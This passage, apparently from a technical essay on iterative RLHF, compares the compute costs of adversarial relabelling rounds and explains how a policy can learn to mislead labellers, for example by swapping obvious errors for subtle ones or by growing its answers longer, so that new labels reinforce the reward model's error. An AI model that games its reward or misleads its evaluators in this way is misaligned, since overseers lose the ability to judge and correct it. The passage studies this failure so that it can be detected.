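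The targeted methods use extra computation in place of human labels, but in different amounts. Bukharin and colleagues' two adversarial rounds raised total compute from 224 to 672 A100 hours. Ackermann and colleagues' three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO.

A developer can save labels by running each round until true quality peaks, because that is where a single round gains the most. But finding the peak requires measuring true quality during training. Without that measurement, shorter rounds are safer, because a policy trained past the peak may be hard to recover. Restarting from the original policy avoids this risk but requires repeating earlier training.

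### When labellers miss the new error

Relabelling corrects an error only if the labellers recognize it. When a policy learns to mislead them, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, new labels reinforce the reward model's error. The gold score in the k-round formula represents quality as the labellers judge it, so even if the score rose forever, true quality might not.

Relabelling can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers are wrong and labellers can spot half of these errors, so they see an error rate of 10%. Relabelling might teach the policy to replace the obvious errors with correct answers, or with subtle errors. Labellers would see no errors in either case, but the true error rate would be 10% in the first and still 20% in the second. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot show which has happened.

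The loop may do more damage than a fixed data set because it lets the policy move further. In the earlier example of labellers who like long answers, doubling the length three times raises the score they give by 0.33 and lowers true quality by 0.90. The labellers would keep favouring the longer answers in each new round, so a developer who relied on their labels would have no reason to stop.

Gold-model experiments cannot reveal this problem, and the experiment by Bai and colleagues cannot either, because its crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the final policies. To detect such errors, a developer would need a separate check in each round, such as a comparison with known answers or a review by experts who have more time and better tools than the labellers.
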